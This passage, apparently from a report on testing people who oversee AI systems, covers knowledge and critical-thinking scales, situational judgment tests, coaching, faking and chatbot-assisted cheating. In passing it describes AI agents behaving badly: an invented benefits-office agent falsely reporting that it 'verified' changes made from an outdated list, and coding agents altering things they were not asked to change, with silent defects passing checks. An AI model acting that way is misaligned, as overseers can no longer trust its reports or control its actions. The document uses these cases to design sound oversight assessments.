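Knowledge tests also go out of date quickly. Before their second course, Bogart and colleagues dropped 17 questions from an earlier test because they judged them outdated, obscure or off topic. One of the outdated questions assumed that a person could identify a chatbot by making ironic remarks. The earlier test also supplied some of the questions in AICOS.

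### Habits of checking

The Critical Thinking in AI Use Scale is a questionnaire in which people rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements about their own behaviour, such as "I try to check whether AI content is reliable". Five statements concern verification, four the motivation to understand how AI works, and four reflection on its effects on society and the environment. The total is the average of the three parts, so it is a poor measure of checking alone. Someone who averages 5 for verification and 3 for each of the other parts gets a total of 3.67, which is lower than the 4.33 for someone who averages 3 for verification and 5 for the others. The verification score would be more useful to an agency interested in oversight.

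In the fact-checking task, 191 adults saw 12 statements, six true and six false, in a chatbot window and marked each as correct, incorrect or unsure. Half the statements linked to a page with relevant information. The others had a link to an irrelevant page, a broken link or no link. People who scored higher on the scale judged the statements more accurately and reported checking them more often and in more ways.

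This result is a partial exception to the poor record of questionnaires in predicting how people rely on AI, possibly because most of the statements concern what people do, whereas other questionnaires cover attitudes or general skill. However, Lau and colleagues chose the sample size to detect a correlation as small as 0.22, so a significant result need not mean a strong relationship. The scores are also only moderately stable, correlating at 0.70 when people repeated the questionnaire after one week and at 0.65 after two.

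Participants had to separate false statements from true ones, so the task measures detection more directly than anything in GLAT or AICOS. But detection was easier than it is at work, because participants knew they had to judge each statement, and half the statements were false. The score was the percentage correct, which does not separate sensitivity from response bias. A participant who marked everything "incorrect" would score 50%. "Unsure" always counted as wrong, although at work it might be the best first response to a claim with a broken link. Participants also did not have to correct or report anything.

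### The Navy scenarios

Bogart and colleagues wanted a test for people who would work with AI but not build it. Their course significantly improved scores on its own short quizzes but not on a general AI literacy test, even after they revised that test to suit the course. At the end of the second course, 13 trainees and five other service members took part in a competition that included scenario questions.

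In one scenario, an AI model predicts failures of aircraft landing gear, and the test-taker compares its predictions with engineers' maintenance reports. Many of the reports contain only vague phrases such as "mechanical issue". The question is how this affects the model, and the right answer is that the model may struggle to learn useful patterns from inconsistent labels.

The competition also had practical tasks. Ten people completed every measure, which allowed the researchers to compare the scenario questions with the revised literacy test:

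| Competition task | Correlation with scenario test | Correlation with literacy test |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining one's choices in writing | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Taking and organising photographs to train an AI model | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Training a model to recognise objects | 0.61 | 0.43 |

The scenario test did better on two of the three tasks. (The paper's text gives the written explanations as the exception, but according to its figures it was the photographs.) With only ten people, the correlation of 0.70 has a confidence interval of about 0.13 to 0.92. The paper describes the correlation of 0.61 as significant, but a two-sided test with ten people requires about 0.63.

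The result is encouraging for scenario questions, but it does not show why they worked. They were about naval situations and also required more reasoning than the literacy test, and Bogart and colleagues plan to find out which mattered. AI experts wrote and reviewed the questions without naval experts, so the questions may not reflect what sailors do.

For oversight, the tasks are a bigger limitation than the sample. Choosing good photographs to train a model is useful, but it doesn't require noticing that a finished system has made a mistake. In the landing-gear question, test-takers are told that the reports are vague and must work out the consequence. The question therefore measures diagnosis, which helps with deciding, but not detection or action.

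### What overseeing an agent involves

A test for people who supervise agents needs scenarios drawn from that work. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who regularly used coding agents. Twelve of them worked at Microsoft, like the researchers. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent had produced anything.

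Developers first set limits. One kept updating a list of things the agent must never delete, while another used the default settings. They then planned the work with the agent, often splitting it into pieces small enough to test separately. While the agent ran, few did more than glance at its log or notice that it was taking unusually long. When an agent went wrong, one developer found that redirecting it rarely worked and preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

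The developers mostly described reviewing finished work, and how closely they reviewed it depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, while another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype for a demonstration. Because an agent asked to fix one thing might change others, developers felt they had to review everything again after a correction.

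Test items should therefore begin with the permissions and the plan, which none of the four instruments above covers in depth. They should also vary the stakes, because a developer who reads every line of a throwaway prototype wastes time better spent on riskier work.

The interviews also give a reason to be careful about the scoring key. Dhanorkar and colleagues found that developers took shortcuts when reviewing, such as treating the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, or treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. But the silent defects in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues passed the automatic checks, so a panel of experienced developers might award points for trusting passed tests, the habit that lets such defects through. The interviews record what developers say they do, and somebody still has to find out which of these practices catch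 errors.

### A proposed test for supervisors of agents

Verí proposes an SJT in which the situation changes after an AI agent has started work. The test-taker might learn that an assumption behind the plan was false, and have to choose between repairing the work, going back to a saved version, starting again and calling for help. In other scenarios, the test-taker would have to keep several agents from interfering with one another's work, or review one agent's output without being swayed by its explanation.

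In an invented example, a benefits office has an AI agent update 300 claimants' addresses from a list. The officer in charge approved the plan and saved a copy of the records beforehand. After 120 updates, a colleague mentions that the list is last year's, but the agent reports that it has "verified" every change. The officer can let the agent finish, tell it to correct its mistakes, stop it and restore the saved copy, or stop it and call the records team.

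Restoring the copy looks best, because the agent's report is no evidence that the addresses are current. In a second version of the question, other staff have entered 40 new claims since the office saved the copy. Restoring it would erase those claims, so the officer should stop the agent and call the records team. If the test included both versions, a memorised rule to restore the saved copy would give the right answer only half the time. The colleague's remark still reveals the problem, though. To test whether people can spot it themselves, the developers would have to delete the remark and leave the old date at the top of the list.

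Verí sets out four studies that such a test would need.

1. Researchers would collect critical incidents from software development, quality assurance, operations, research and office work. Experts would rate the possible responses for safety, effectiveness and quality of evidence. Trial participants would think aloud, to show whether the items test the intended decision or only obscure knowledge.
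2. The same people would take the new test together with GLAT or AICOS-S, the critical-thinking scale and the questionnaire on reliance. If knowledge, checking, reliance and control of agents are separate skills, a statistical model with several factors should fit the scores better than a model with one general "AI competence".
3. People would supervise a real agent in a sandbox, a closed environment where its mistakes do no harm. Researchers would record what access they granted, when they changed the plan or restarted, what they verified and whether their final report was accurate.
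4. Researchers would examine samples of people's finished work after 30 and 60 days, looking for unsupported claims, unauthorised actions, incomplete evidence, poor recovery from mistakes and work that somebody had to redo.

Two of the second study's measures are self-reports, and the others are scored tests. Self-ratings and test scores barely correlate even when both concern AI literacy, so a model with several factors might fit better simply because the formats differ. To rule this out, researchers would have to measure each skill in at least two formats.

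The third study would be the first of the four to observe detecting, deciding and acting together, provided the researchers knew which of the agent's outputs were wrong. But an agency that can put people in front of a real agent in a sandbox may not need to ask them what they would do. The SJT would then be worth using only if it were much cheaper or covered emergencies that are hard to stage, and if its scores agreed closely enough with what people did in the sandbox.

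The fourth study is closest to what an employer wants to know, but 60 days is too short to compare people on rare, serious mistakes. Researchers would have to rely on more common failings, such as missing evidence, and then show that people who avoid those also avoid the serious mistakes.

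## Coaching, practice and leaked items

If people must pass a test to oversee an AI system, they will prepare for it, and their scores will rise. An officer may score higher because they have learned to check a claim properly, learned which answers earn points, or heard from a colleague which questions come up. Only learning to check claims makes them a better overseer, but the score report looks the same in all three cases.

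Some preparation also makes scores more accurate. *Effects of Organizationally Endorsed Coaching on Performance and Validity* (Stemig, Sackett and Lievens, 2015) cites Samuel Messick's 1981 point that people who are anxious or new to the format may score below their true level, and that preparation can correct this. This correction alone probably doesn't explain large gains. According to *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, a 2025 review, merely familiarising people with a test reduces their anxiety but has a negligible effect on their scores.

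### Teaching people how the scoring works

In *Threats to the operational use of situational judgment tests*, Cullen, Sackett and Lievens (2006) developed strategies for raising scores on two SJTs that were candidates for use in college admissions, and taught the strategies to undergraduates by video. Coached students scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than uncoached students on one test and 0.22 lower on the other.

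Because of how the first test was scored, students could gain more than a full standard deviation just by avoiding extreme ratings. This can happen when the score is the distance from the panel's ratings. On the benefits item, someone who picks whole numbers from 1 to 7 at random will be off by an average of about 2.3 points per option, compared with 1.75 for someone who rates every option 4. The rescaling described earlier removes most of this advantage.

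Coaches can also teach candidates which qualities are scored. *The use of Situational Judgment Tests in Admission to Higher Education* (Buyse, 2011) cites a laboratory study in which a ten-minute explanation of those qualities raised scores by 0.34 standard deviations. Few people could improve the qualities themselves much in ten minutes, so most of the gain probably came from knowing what was scored.

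### Paid coaching in medical admissions

The effect of coaching is difficult to measure because laboratory volunteers have little reason to try hard, and in real admissions the people who pay for coaching differ from those who don't. Lievens, Buyse and colleagues (2012) dealt with both problems in *The effects of coaching on situational judgment tests in high-stakes selection* by studying candidates for medical and dental school in Belgium. According to Buyse's thesis, the study covered 894 people who failed the entrance exam in July and took it again in August with different questions. Between the two exams, 218 of them paid for coaching on the SJT.

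| Group | July score | August score | Gain in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid for coaching | 11.1 | 16.2 | 1.05 |
| Did not pay | 12.5 | 14.7 | 0.46 |

The coached group gained 0.59 standard deviations more than the uncoached group. But coached people also differed in other ways, such as having better-educated fathers and using more free preparation. The researchers therefore used 46 variables to estimate each person's probability of paying for coaching, and compared coached and uncoached people with similar probabilities. This reduced the estimated difference to 0.50, or 0.53 when they kept only close matches.

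Even 0.50 may be too high. The coached group scored 0.20 standard deviations lower than their matches in July, and low scores are partly bad luck that tends not to recur. If July and August scores correlated at 0.5, luck would explain about 0.1 standard deviations of the effect and leave about 0.4. That would still matter, because about 66% of similar coached candidates would reach a pass mark that half of uncoached candidates reach.

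The matched estimates were 0.45 for a science knowledge test and 0.34 for a cognitive ability test, so the SJT was, if anything, the easiest of the three to coach for. Buyse leaves open whether candidates had really become better at dealing with patients.

### Coaching offered to everyone

Stemig and colleagues studied that question in 1,085 people who took the same exam for the first time in July 2008. The test developers had published a free brochure with about ten practice items and their answers, and medical schools ran free information sessions with similar material.

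| Preparation | Share who used it | Difference in SJT score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Free information session | 41% | +0.51 |
| Practice items in the free brochure | 69% | +0.39 |
| Paid online coaching | 18% | +0.16 |
| Paid private tutor | 8% | −0.19 |

Adjusting for school rank and parents' education barely changed these differences. But these candidates had no earlier score to compare with, so the differences don't show that free coaching works or that paid tutors do harm. In Buyse's data, leaving out the July scores cut the estimated effect of paid coaching from 0.59 to 0.30, even after matching on the 46 other variables. If weaker candidates hired tutors and stronger ones went to information sessions, the table understates the value of tutors and overstates that of the sessions.

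Stemig and colleagues also report that coaching did not damage the test's validity. Among 154 candidates who went on to take courses in interpersonal skills, SJT scores correlated with grades at 0.169, and at 0.153 after controlling for coaching. If coaching had merely inflated some people's scores, controlling for it should have strengthened the correlation. But with 154 people, the 95% confidence interval around 0.169 runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, so the study could have missed a considerable loss of validity. The study also had no comparison group of students who took the test before coaching existed.

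The evidence on whether coaching improved the skill itself is just as weak. Only people who did the brochure's practice items got significantly better grades in the interpersonal courses, and the researchers suspect this is because conscientious people both read brochures and study harder. They conclude that coaching did not seem to transfer. But people who attended information sessions had grades about a third of a standard deviation higher than similar students, which narrowly missed statistical significance, so the sessions may have taught them something.

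### Retaking the test

Some of the gain occurs without coaching. *Retest effects in operational selection settings* (Lievens, Buyse and Sackett, 2005), an earlier study of the Belgian exam, found that people who retook it scored a third of a standard deviation higher on the SJT. Among people with the same exam score, those who passed on their first attempt later did better in their studies than those who needed two.

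Repeated attempts also give people more chances to pass by luck. The officer described earlier, whose long-run average is 58, reaches a pass mark of 60 about one time in three. In three attempts, the officer has about a 70% chance of passing at least once, even without learning anything. An agency that allows retakes should therefore record the number of attempts and use different items each time.

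### Who gets coached

Paid coaching raises a fairness problem. Stemig and colleagues found that candidates with better-educated parents were more likely to hire a tutor, and those who expected medical school to strain their finances were less likely to. The correlations were small, at 0.10 or below. Attendance at the free information sessions followed much the same pattern, so making coaching free did not ensure that everyone got it.

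According to UCAS's *Beyond the scores*, the organisers of the UCAT (formerly the UKCAT), a British admissions test, advise candidates to spend 25 to 30 hours preparing and do not endorse any commercial course. Some institutions try to reach the candidates who are least likely to pay for a course. The University of Sheffield's *Applications open for free University UCAT preparation course for Access+ students* announces a free online course for 2026, only for students on its Access+ programme.

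Test makers have an interest in saying that paid coaching does little. Acuity Insights' *Are situational judgment tests like Casper vulnerable to coaching effects?* reports that preparation by outside companies explained only 2% of the variation in scores on its own test. But if a fifth of candidates had used such companies, 2% would correspond to a gap of about 0.36 standard deviations between them and everyone else.

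A benefits office can avoid much of this by holding a preparation session for all its officers during working hours. Avoiding it would be harder if many employers required the same certificate. Stemig and colleagues expect coaching to matter most for large testing programmes and sought-after jobs, and a widely recognised oversight certificate might also attract commercial coaching.

### "Verify, then escalate"

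The easiest thing to teach candidates for an oversight test would be a slogan such as "verify, then escalate", meaning choose the answer that involves checking the AI's output and telling somebody about the problem. A candidate who knows the slogan gets full points on the benefits item without noticing any fault because, as shown earlier, option B stands out even without the scenario.

People hardly need coaching on items whose right answer is obvious. *Review of Situational Judgment Test (SJT) Prototype Development Process and Materials* (Sullivan, Burgoyne and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar problem in a test for promotion in the US Air Force. In one incident collected for the test, a sergeant openly calls foreign contractors uneducated and lazy. Intervening is so much better than the alternatives that it is difficult to write a plausible wrong answer. An AI oversight item has the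 same problem if its wrong answer is "Ignore the AI's mistake".

The slogan stops working once some of the AI's recommendations are correct and needless escalation costs points. Suppose a test contains 20 claims, each with its full file, and the tool is wrong about ten of them. Officers choose among the same three responses every time:

| Response | Points if the tool is right | Points if the tool is wrong |
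|---|---|---|
| Sign the recommendation | +3 | −3 |
| Correct it and report the fault | −3 | +3 |
| Hold the claim and refer it to a specialist | −1 | +2 |

Referring a correct recommendation loses a point because it delays the claimant and wastes the specialist's time. Referring a wrong one earns less than correcting it because the officer could have settled the claim at once. The maximum is 60 points. An officer who refers everything gets 10, while one who signs or "corrects" everything gets 0. An officer who reads the files, judges 16 of the 20 correctly and never refers a claim gets 36. If the tool had been wrong every time, referring everything would have earned 40.

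Raising the penalty until referring everything earns no points would also penalize officers who are right to ask for help. Under the current scoring, referral is the best choice when an officer who has read the file puts the chance of a fault between about 44% and 67%. If referral were not the best choice at 50%, officers would learn to guess when they can't tell.

A coach would then look for something else to teach, such as the number of wrong recommendations to expect. If every version of the test had ten, candidates who had found only six could go back and object to the four most suspicious recommendations they had approved. Developers can prevent this by varying the number and not announcing it.

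The coach might next study the faults and write a checklist that tells officers to compare the names, check the dates and look for a letter from the employer. Officers who follow that checklist at work will catch real errors, so at this point the coaching has become training. But they may still miss faults that are not on the list, such as a tool that applies last year's income limit. Developers should therefore keep a few kinds of fault out of all practice material and score them separately. If coached officers improve only on the familiar kinds, they have learned a narrower skill than the certificate implies.

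Changing the scoring key is another defence, but only if the facts of the situation change too. Sullivan and colleagues note that deciding alone can be very effective for a senior leader and unwise for a junior one. A developer could use the same file twice, once for an officer with authority to overturn a refusal and once for a trainee who must consult a supervisor. The slogan would then be right for the trainee and too slow for the officer. Secretly changing the key without changing the situation would penalise people for good judgment.

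### Leaked items and item banks

Items from a fixed test also leak. Buyse had to drop the 2008 results of the exam's cognitive ability test because of security breaches. Suppose each officer who takes a 20-item test remembers eight items at random and passes on the answers. After five officers, the next candidate would know the answers to about 92% of the items on average. A candidate who could answer half the items unaided would then score about 96% on average.

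If each officer instead gets 20 items drawn at random from a bank of 200, the next candidate will know only about 18% of their items and can expect to score 59%, but after 25 officers, a candidate would know about 64% of their items. The National Research Council considers it essential for large programmes to keep replacing test forms. It suggests that items asking people to judge a single action would be quicker to produce in quantity, but says researchers still need to find out whether these items remain valid when candidates have been coached.

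Using several versions of each file, like the four versions of Ms Novak's claim, gives further protection. Someone who has heard that "Novak was laid off, so object" will get two of the four versions wrong. But a large bank doesn't protect against a general rule. If escalating is the best answer to all 200 items, candidates who know this can answer every item correctly without having seen any of them.

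Language models can now write items cheaply. *Automated Generation of Situational Judgment Tests for Civil Aviation Flight Attendants* describes a system that turns interviews about critical incidents into SJT items. Experts judged the items, and the paper calls for validation with large-scale data. *What Reaches Expert Review?* (2026), a study of questionnaire items, argues that when a model can produce thousands of plausible items, the main problem becomes deciding which ones experts should review.

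Items that look plausible can still be bad. The American Institutes for Research (AIR), a research organisation, told its model about the target population and good practice in item writing, but AIR (2025) reports that a pilot with about 700 people still produced statistical warning signs. Simulated test-takers are a doubtful substitute for such pilots, especially when the test is used to award a certificate and identifying low scorers matters most. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) found that model-generated answers can be highly consistent with one another but fail to represent people at the lower end of the scale.

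New versions also have to be equivalent to the old ones. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) had ChatGPT write new versions of five tests and gave both versions to people. The old and new tests were equally difficult on average, but people's scores on them correlated at only 0.46. Short, unreliable tests can correlate weakly even when they measure the same thing, so the new items may be no worse than the old. But if half the candidates passed each version, about one in three would pass one and fail the other.

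Someone also has to read each generated file for an oversight test as closely as candidates should. A model that writes a twelve-page claim may introduce a contradiction by accident, and an alert candidate would lose points for finding it.

### Coaching as training

Supporters of such tests might reply that coaching is welcome, because an agency wants its overseers to learn and benefits if a test makes them practise checking files. This is a good argument for tests that require people to find faults. In Messick's terms, coaching that improves the underlying ability raises scores without making them less valid.

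It is a weaker argument for ordinary SJTs, because practising for them can consist of learning which answers sound responsible. An agency could find out by randomly assigning officers to take a course now or later, then giving both groups the SJT and a set of unfamiliar files. If the course raised SJT scores but not sensitivity (d') on the files, officers would have learned the scoring key. (Whether gains on files carry over to everyday work is a question for the next section but one.)

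Rockstuhl and colleagues compare SJTs to school mathematics, where pupils who get only a mark for the final answer can't tell whether they set up the wrong equation or solved the right one badly. An officer whose only feedback is that B was the best answer may conclude that they should report more faults, when in fact they misread the letter. For training, the office should go through the file with the officer and explain where the evidence was. This gives away the item, so the office needs a separate set for certification.

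## Faking, and answers supplied by AI

Suppose an officer would sign Ms Novak's refusal late on a Friday without opening the file. If the test asks what they would do, and a certificate depends on the answer, they will probably say they would approve the claim and report the fault. This is faking, which *Situational judgment tests and their predictiveness of college students' success* (Peeters and Lievens, 2005) defines as consciously distorting one's answers to get a better score. On an SJT, people mostly fake by claiming they would do things they would not.

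An officer who picks an answer because they know it is best is not faking if they were asked what they should do. They have the knowledge, even if they might not use it. If a chatbot picks the answer, the score doesn't measure the officer at all. Rewording the question can reduce faking but doesn't stop officers from using chatbots. A supervisor in the room can prevent that, but still can't tell what an officer would do at work.

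### "Would" and "should"

A behaviour instruction ("What would you do?") encourages faking because an honest answer can lose points and nobody can check whether an answer is true. It also penalises self-knowledge. An officer who admits that, when tired, they sign whatever the tool proposes gets no points for showing the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 mentions.

A knowledge instruction ("What should you do?") removes the reason to lie, but it leaves open whether the officer would act on the knowledge.

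*Effects of Response Instructions on Faking a Situational Judgment Test* (Nguyen, Biderman and McDaniel, 2005) compared the two instructions on the same 31 scenarios. For each scenario, 203 students chose the best and worst responses, and then the ones they would be most and least likely to make. They took the test twice, once answering honestly and once as if applying for a customer service job.

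| Instruction | Order | Honest score | Faked score | Effect of faking, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Honest first | 14.4 | 16.7 | +0.34 |
| Behaviour | Faking first | 13.0 | 14.1 | +0.15 |
| Knowledge | Honest first | 20.7 | 18.9 | −0.34 |
| Knowledge | Faking first | 18.5 | 21.0 | +0.45 |

Under the behaviour instruction, faking raised scores whether people faked first or second, but under the knowledge instruction, people scored higher in whichever round came first. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that everyone did their best in the first round and then, when told to do something different, replaced good answers with worse ones. They conclude that knowledge scores are relatively immune to faking, but call this tentative because they did not ask participants how they had changed their answers.

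The students also faked poorly. When told to fake, they scored only 14 to 17 under the behaviour instruction. They had just scored 19 to 21 by picking the best and worst responses to the same scenarios, and could have repeated those choices. Candidates with a job at stake might hold back less.

### Faking and validity

Faking would not change how people rank if it raised everyone's score by the same amount. Peeters and Lievens tested whether it also makes scores less informative. They gave 291 psychology students in Belgium a 23-item SJT about student life, and randomly assigned each student either to say honestly what they would do or to choose the answers that would make the best impression.

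The fakers scored 0.89 standard deviations higher than the honest students. They made up about half of the sample but 76% of its top quarter. Scores correlated with university grades at 0.33 among honest students and 0.09 among fakers. Correcting for the narrower range of the fakers' scores raised their correlation only to 0.11.

In a real group of candidates, some fake and others don't. If the group resembled Peeters and Lievens's whole sample, and fakers were no better or worse as students, the correlation would be about 0.19, well below 0.33. Honest candidates would also lose places to those who fake.

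A fixed pass mark is more vulnerable than a ranking, because more people pass even if everyone's score rises by the same amount. If scores on this test follow a bell curve and the pass mark is 14, about 26% of honest students would pass, compared with 62% of fakers.

There are two reasons not to apply these figures directly to real candidates. First, Peeters and Lievens describe the experiment as a worst case, since people who are ordered to fake do so more than people who only have a reason to. They cite a meta-analysis of other kinds of tests in which faking raised scores by 0.73 standard deviations when people were told to fake in a laboratory, but by 0.30 when they had real motives. Job applicants scored only 0.17 higher than existing employees. Second, the two groups of students were in effect answering different questions. Choosing the answer that makes the best impression is close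 to a knowledge task, and knowing good study habits may predict grades less well than having them.

In the fact-checking study described earlier, people who reported checking AI output more often were better at judging a chatbot's statements. Participants had no certificate to gain by exaggerating. If the score counted toward one, everyone would have a reason to claim good habits, and the questionnaire could lose much of its value.

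### Real applicants

Lievens, Sackett and Buyse (2009), in *The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*, studied 2,184 candidates for medical college who were taking the test for real. They randomly gave candidates either a knowledge or a behaviour instruction for the same test content. Neither average scores nor validity differed meaningfully between the two groups.

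Applicants who are asked what they would do probably report what they think they should do. *Effects of response instructions on situational judgment test performance in operational selection* (2021) supports this. It compared 275 applicants for medical residencies with 946 current residents who took an SJT for their own development. Applicants scored higher, and their "should" and "would" answers were closer together. But applicants and residents may differ in other ways, so the higher stakes for applicants may not explain the whole difference.

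People can also fake their answers without raising their scores. De Leng and colleagues (2019) tested the same medical applicants at low and high stakes and found that they gave more extreme ratings when the stakes were high. Because extreme ratings can lose points, scores rose only under scoring methods that corrected for people's rating habits.

In the 2009 study, scores under knowledge instructions still correlated more highly with cognitive ability than scores under behaviour instructions did. This gives employers a reason to consider behaviour instructions, which tend to produce smaller score differences between demographic groups, according to the National Research Council. For a certificate, though, a knowledge instruction is better because it does not put honest officers at a disadvantage. The certificate should then state only that the officer knows what to do.

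### How well chatbots answer

Language models have been able to answer SJTs reasonably well since soon after ChatGPT appeared. Borchert, Hickman and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of ChatGPT on the Situational Judgement Test*, found that the February 2023 version earned 76% of the marks on a practice paper for the British junior doctors' test, although it got full marks on only 9% of the questions. A year later, Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues (2024) found that language models could outperform people at judging social situations (*Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments*). Schlegel and colleagues, cited earlier, found that six models averaged 81% on five tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people.

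More recent models still lose many marks on such tests. In *Artificial Professionalism*, Ahmed, Mansoor and colleagues (2026) gave the free versions of six chatbots an official practice paper for British doctors applying for specialty training. In April 2026, the chatbots scored between 59% and 71%, averaging 66%. They got 80% of the marks for choosing the three best actions from a list, but 57% for putting actions in order.

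The apparent weakness at ranking may come largely from the marking, so it does not mean that chatbots have become worse since 2023. Ahmed and colleagues gave a mark only for each action in exactly the right position, so swapping two neighbouring actions in a list of five lost 40% of the marks. The real exam gives partial credit. Borchert and colleagues did too, and in their study ChatGPT scored higher on ranking (80%) than on multiple choice (65%).

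The scores in the 2026 study could also be too high or too low for other reasons. The answer key had been online since 2023, so the models may have had access to it, but a candidate could now use a newer or paid model, which would probably do better. The study included no human scores, so it does not show whether a chatbot would outscore a typical doctor. Ahmed and colleagues do cite an earlier result in which GPT-4 scored at the 92nd percentile of applicants on PREview, the American test of professional conduct.

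Items that depend on one employer's priorities may be harder for chatbots. *You Are Rejected!* (2025) tested several models on a company's personality questionnaire for software engineers. The models tended to choose the traits of a generic "ideal worker" rather than those the company wanted. But the study used only one questionnaire, and each model answered it only once.

Such items would give an oversight test limited protection, because a candidate can paste the office's rules into a chatbot along with the question. Attaching a twelve-page file to the benefits item would not prevent chatbot use either, because a current model can read the file.

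### How many candidates use them

Chatbots' abilities are a poor guide to how candidates use them. Robie, Wingate and colleagues (2026), in *Candidate generative AI use in pre-hire employment assessments*, asked 5,675 job applicants in the third quarter of 2024 whether they had used generative AI on an assessment. Fewer than 3% said they had used only generative AI, and up to 19% said they had combined it with other resources such as search engines. Reported use was higher in a second group of 3,356 applicants a year later. People may not admit to cheating, so the true figures are probably higher.

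In *Testing After ChatGPT*, Dabdoub and Pool compared large samples of job applicants from before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They found almost no change in scores on two cognitive tests and a personality test. They did not include an SJT.

However, a stable average score can hide chatbot use among the top scorers. Suppose 5% of candidates use a chatbot and each gains one standard deviation. The average rises by only 0.05 standard deviations, which is easy to miss. But about one in six of the candidates who reach the old cutoff for the top tenth will have used a chatbot.

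The effect on validity is also uncertain. Lievens and Dunlop (2025), in *Effects of applicants' use of Generative AI in personnel selection*, compare AI to a coach and argue that it could affect scores and validity for better or worse. A chatbot might help a capable candidate show what they know by explaining a confusing question, just as familiarity with the format can, but it can't do so by supplying the answers.

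### Warnings, detection and supervision

Warnings are easy to give and help somewhat. In the study by Robie and colleagues, applicants who read a warning reported less AI use, and there was limited evidence that a warning about the consequences worked best. But the study relied on self-reports, and a warning might also make people less willing to admit to using AI.

Detecting AI use is less promising. When candidates choose from a list, they leave no text to analyse. When they write answers, there is text to check, but MacIntosh and colleagues note that admissions staff are increasingly unable to tell students' written reflections from AI-generated ones. Software would have to be very accurate to justify an accusation. If 20 of 200 officers used a chatbot, and a detector flagged 70% of them and 5% of the others, it would flag 14 users and nine non-users, so almost two in five of the flagged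 officers would be innocent.

The remaining option is proctoring, where someone watches candidates take the test, in person or by camera. In Virginia Tech's *The days of unproctored testing may be over* (2025), the psychologist Louis Hickman predicts that "few, if any, unproctored tests will remain safe" from cheating with language models. MacIntosh and colleagues also favour real-time tests of judgment, especially proctored ones, though their lead author works for a company that sells such tests.

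Proctoring is expensive for an employer with thousands of applicants around the world, but a benefits office can spend a morning testing its own officers in a supervised room with locked-down computers. Weaker precautions are hard to justify if a certificate depends on the result.

### AI aids in a test for overseers

When a candidate secretly uses a chatbot to answer a situational judgment test, the score no longer describes the candidate. In a test for AI overseers, copying the chatbot's answers may also be a sign of the fault the test is meant to detect, which is accepting AI output without checking it. If the test is unproctored, a candidate who does this could still get a high score.

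But using AI does not by itself show this dependence. Some candidates may check the chatbot's answer and reject it when it is wrong, which is close to the competence an agency wants. Robie and colleagues found no systematic relationship between AI use and applicants' scores for potential job fit. Many overseers may also use AI legitimately at work. For example, a benefits office might give its officers an approved assistant that summarises files and answers questions about them, as well as the tool that recommends decisions.

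In the simplest test, officers see the tool's recommendation and the file, and decide without the assistant. This most clearly measures whether they know the rules and can find the evidence. It doesn't show what they do when a summary is available and they no longer need to open the letter from Ms Novak's employer. It may also underrate some capable people. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of entrepreneurship and hiring, found that among people from non-English-speaking countries, AI helped experts significantly more than non-experts, which made the experts easier to identify.

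A second kind of test gives officers the approved tools they have at work. Mirowska, in *A Consideration of Immediate and Long‐Term Consequences of Generative AI Usage*, argues that organisations should consider how to build AI use into selection so that they assess the right criteria, and this design includes it. The risk is that officers can pass by copying the assistant. If the assistant is right about 18 of 20 files, an officer who copies all its answers scores 18, well above a pass mark of 16. How well scores distinguish between officers also depends on who gains more from the assistant. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* describes how AI can make scores less informative in some settings and more informative where it mainly helps the stronger candidates.

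A third kind of test includes an assistant that is sometimes wrong, on files where the developers know the right answer. Suppose it is right about 12 of 20 files and wrong about eight, and that its mistakes include both missed faults and false alarms. Three invented officers might do as follows:

| Officer | Correct when the assistant is right (12 files) | Correct when it is wrong (8 files) | Total |
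|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the assistant | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Ignores the assistant | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Uses it and checks the file | 11 | 6 | 17 |

The total separates the officer who copies the assistant from the other two, and the third column shows why. The officer who ignores the assistant and the one who uses it well differ by only one file, which could easily be luck. A test of this length can therefore detect blind copying, but not finer differences in how people use the assistant.

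This design still needs proctoring, because an officer could otherwise paste the file into a better chatbot. Consulting a second AI can be a sensible way to check the first, but different models' mistakes may overlap. In the study by Ahmed and colleagues, the six chatbots' scores on individual questions correlated at 0.40 on average, so they tended to do poorly on some of the same questions. An office that wants officers to use a second AI should approve one and include it in the test.

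An assistant that is wrong about eight of 20 files is also far less reliable than anything an office would buy, and officers may become suspicious after the first few mistakes. A more realistic error rate would need many more files. The instructions should tell officers only that the assistant can make mistakes, as it can at work.

For a certificate, an agency would do best to combine the first and third designs, using different files for each. The part without the assistant shows whether officers can find the evidence themselves, and the part with it shows whether they still look for the evidence when they have help. Once officers have passed both, testing only with the approved tools makes sense as practice for the job.

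## Whether test performance carries over to real oversight

When an officer passes a well-designed, supervised test without faking or secret help, the benefits office would like to conclude that the officer will catch errors in real claims. Psychologists call this carryover from test to job "transfer", and it can fail in several ways. The officer may know what to do but not do it, or do it in a test but not with a full queue of claims. They may catch the current tool's errors but miss those of its successor. After a year of relying on the tool, they may also have lost the skill they showed on the test.

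Most of the evidence comes from doctors and drivers, because researchers can compare their test results with cancers missed and cars crashed.

### Knowing about AI errors and catching them

Someone who has learned that AI makes convincing mistakes ought to be harder to mislead. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the doctors, chosen at random, got recommendations without errors. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

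Doctors given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given flawed ones averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20). If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, doctors lost about 28 points on each of those cases. The recommendations were optional, but about 70% of the doctors in each group used them, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

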